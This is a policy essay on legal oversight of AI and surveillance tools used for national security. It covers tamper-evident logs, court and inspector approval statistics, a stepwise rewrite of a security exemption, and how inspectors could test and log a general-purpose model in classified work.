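HunchLab's logs were gone after its maker sold the product, and a Texas deputy deleted messages about Border Patrol tips from his phone. The French law required the software to leave a trace of every alert. A security exemption could require the same kind of record, stored where neither the vendor nor an officer can delete it.

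One method is to give each log entry a short code calculated from its content and the previous entry's code. If anyone changes or removes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. If the agency sends its newest code to the inspector every night, it can't change earlier entries without the inspector noticing, and the code reveals nothing about the operation.

US surveillance law offers a clear model for publishing counts. Since 2015 the US courts have had to publish how many applications the surveillance court granted, modified or denied, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. An agency can give a range when an exact number might help an adversary. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported only that between 500 and 999 people were targets of the court's electronic surveillance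 orders in 2025. But counts cover only what officials choose or have to report, as New Orleans found with face recognition.

Reviewers with security clearance can examine material that the public can't see. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a panel of technology experts who joined inspections at MI5 and the other British intelligence agencies. Inspectors also have a framework for identifying AI within their remit, including AI features inside ordinary software. But in 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, and the Commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

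The law may also block access. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the main parliamentary oversight bodies in six democracies and found that the statutes giving these bodies access to secrets often exclude particular ongoing operations. A better rule would let an agency delay access briefly, for a stated reason, but never refuse it.

The last design choice is what to require when data leaves the agency. The EU's 2016 directive on police data requires an authority that passes on restricted data to tell the recipient about the restrictions. The Border Patrol's "whisper stops" show why a stronger rule is needed, because local officers could write them up as ordinary traffic stops. Laperruque cites a Chicago police training slide on face recognition that read, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." A law could require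 officers to record every tip from another agency in their reports and prosecutors to disclose it to the defence.

### One clause, rewritten in three steps

Suppose a government starts with the sentence "This law does not apply to AI used for national security." This exemption requires nothing of an agency that uses it, and nobody outside the agency can tell when it is doing so.

The first rewrite ties the exemption to a named system and purpose.

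> This law does not apply to an AI system that an agency uses only for national security, if a minister has signed a certificate naming the system and its purpose and sent the certificate to the inspector.

This requires some paperwork and puts a minister's name on the decision. The burden is greater if the agency also wants to use the system against ordinary smugglers, because then it can't have a certificate. The inspector learns that the system exists, but nothing is made public.

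The second rewrite lifts only the duty to publish.

A certificate removes only the duty to publish. The agency must test the system before using it, log every use, and show the inspector the results and the logs. In an emergency, the agency may start using the system immediately and finish the tests within 90 days.

The agency now has to pay for realistic test cases and people to run them, and outside emergencies it may wait months for a tool it wants. A few more people learn how often the system is wrong, and any of them could leak that information, but the public still learns nothing.

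The third rewrite adds a judge, an end date and conditions on sharing.

A judge must approve each certificate, within three working days if the agency has already started using the system in an emergency. The certificate lapses after two years, and a judge may renew it only if the tests and logs show that the system meets the accuracy target set at the start. Each year, the inspector publishes how many certificates judges approved and refused and, in broad bands, how often agencies used the systems. An agency that passes on a result must label it as coming from the system, and prosecutors must disclose it to the defendant.

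This step has the most serious drawbacks. The agency could lose a tool it depends on, and prosecutors might drop cases to protect a source, as the Border Patrol had proposed doing. The public gets yearly totals, and a defendant learns that software was involved, which may reveal a little about what the software looks for.

### Two known cases

If American law had contained this clause, the ordinary law would probably have applied in full to the Border Patrol's licence-plate programme, because agents used the software to look for drugs and cash and so it did not serve only national security. If a minister had signed a certificate anyway, an inspector could have matched the logged tips to the labelled police reports and counted how many stops found anything. That count would have included Alek Schott's stop. The disclosure rule would not have helped him, because nobody charged him with a crime.

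A requirement to log every use would probably have missed the FBI's drop-down filter, because officials did not regard using it as a search and so nobody logged it. A requirement to log every result the system shows to a person would be better, because officials would not decide what counts as a use. But no wording can stop legislators from changing the law after a breach, as they did for Europol.

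### Would the safeguards work in practice?

The headline figures seem to support critics who call outside approval a formality. According to IPCO, British judges refused one of 3,059 applications for targeted interception in 2024, and 13 applications of all kinds. The US Department of Justice reported that the surveillance court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025.

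The final figures leave out earlier stages of review. The American government first submits a proposed application. Of the 257 that the court counted in 2025, judges approved 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so about 39% were not approved as first written. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports that Judge James Boasberg, who served on the court, cited a lower figure, about 20% modified, when he rejected the "rubber stamp" charge. In Britain, judges asked for more information in 93 cases.

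Historical comparisons are difficult for the same reason. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the American court rejected 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years and then denied 26 in full in 2017. Some of that increase may be because the 2017 figure includes proposed applications, while earlier reports counted final ones.

None of these rates shows whether judges catch bad applications, because nobody knows how many were bad. An inspector could check this by submitting a few deliberately faulty applications, much as testers try to carry fake weapons past airport scanners.

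Oversight costs the overseer a modest amount. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, or about £25,000 for each of the roughly 600 authorities it oversees, not counting what the agencies spend on compliance. The budget is about 4% lower than the year before, and IPCO warns that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

The Home Secretary sets IPCO's budget and is also the minister responsible for MI5, which IPCO inspects. This adds to the worry that reviewers may come to serve the agencies they inspect, and IPCO did withdraw a correct finding about Agent X when MI5 disputed it. Malik and colleagues propose letting an oversight committee question, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed a system. They reason that a false written report is easy to produce, while several people would struggle to keep up a false story under repeated questioning. They know of no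 direct test of this idea in classified oversight, and they concede that legislators tend to neglect such laborious work. Reviewers also need protection from dismissal, which the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on independent agencies has made harder to provide in the United States.

There is little evidence on whether reviewers leak. Two disclosures came from the agencies' side, one by Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, and one by an MI5 officer who told a journalist about Agent X. They are weak evidence that reviewers are safer, because agencies employ far more people than inspectorates do. Sensible rules would keep the number of reviewers small and let them read the most sensitive files only on the agency's premises.

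### An advanced model in classified work

The rewritten clause assumes a system with one task. For a general-purpose model, the certificate would have to name the tasks it covers, and each new kind of task would need its own approval. Approval for translation, for example, would not cover profiling.

Each new version of the model would need testing too. If a judge will tolerate a serious error in at most one task in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 varied practice tasks with no serious error, by the 3/n rule for clean records. Software could often run that many in days.

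The log would have to record the steps an AI agent takes as well as its final report. The government would have to keep it, because a developer may be unable to see classified use, as Anthropic found at the Pentagon. The inspector would also need to question the model directly. For public models, Ortega proposes that a government agency investigating an incident should get extensive access to a model's answers and some access to its internal workings, and be able to order all relevant developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. Ortega notes that developers could write safety arguments for models they use only internally. In classified work, the agency using the model could write that argument with the developer, and the inspector would receive the 24-hour notice whenever an event weakened it.

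The inspector would also need a published standard to test against. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the White House is not publishing its framework for advanced models and is sharing the details only with participating companies.

Malik and colleagues would also require notice to a legislative committee within 72 hours of a decision to deploy software that can launch cyberattacks without a person approving each one. The notice would confirm that officials had completed the legal and proportionality reviews, and would identify the targets and the foreseeable damage to others, but not the underlying intelligence. Purely defensive tools would not need a notice. At most one of the six committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, so nearly every country would have to change its law first.
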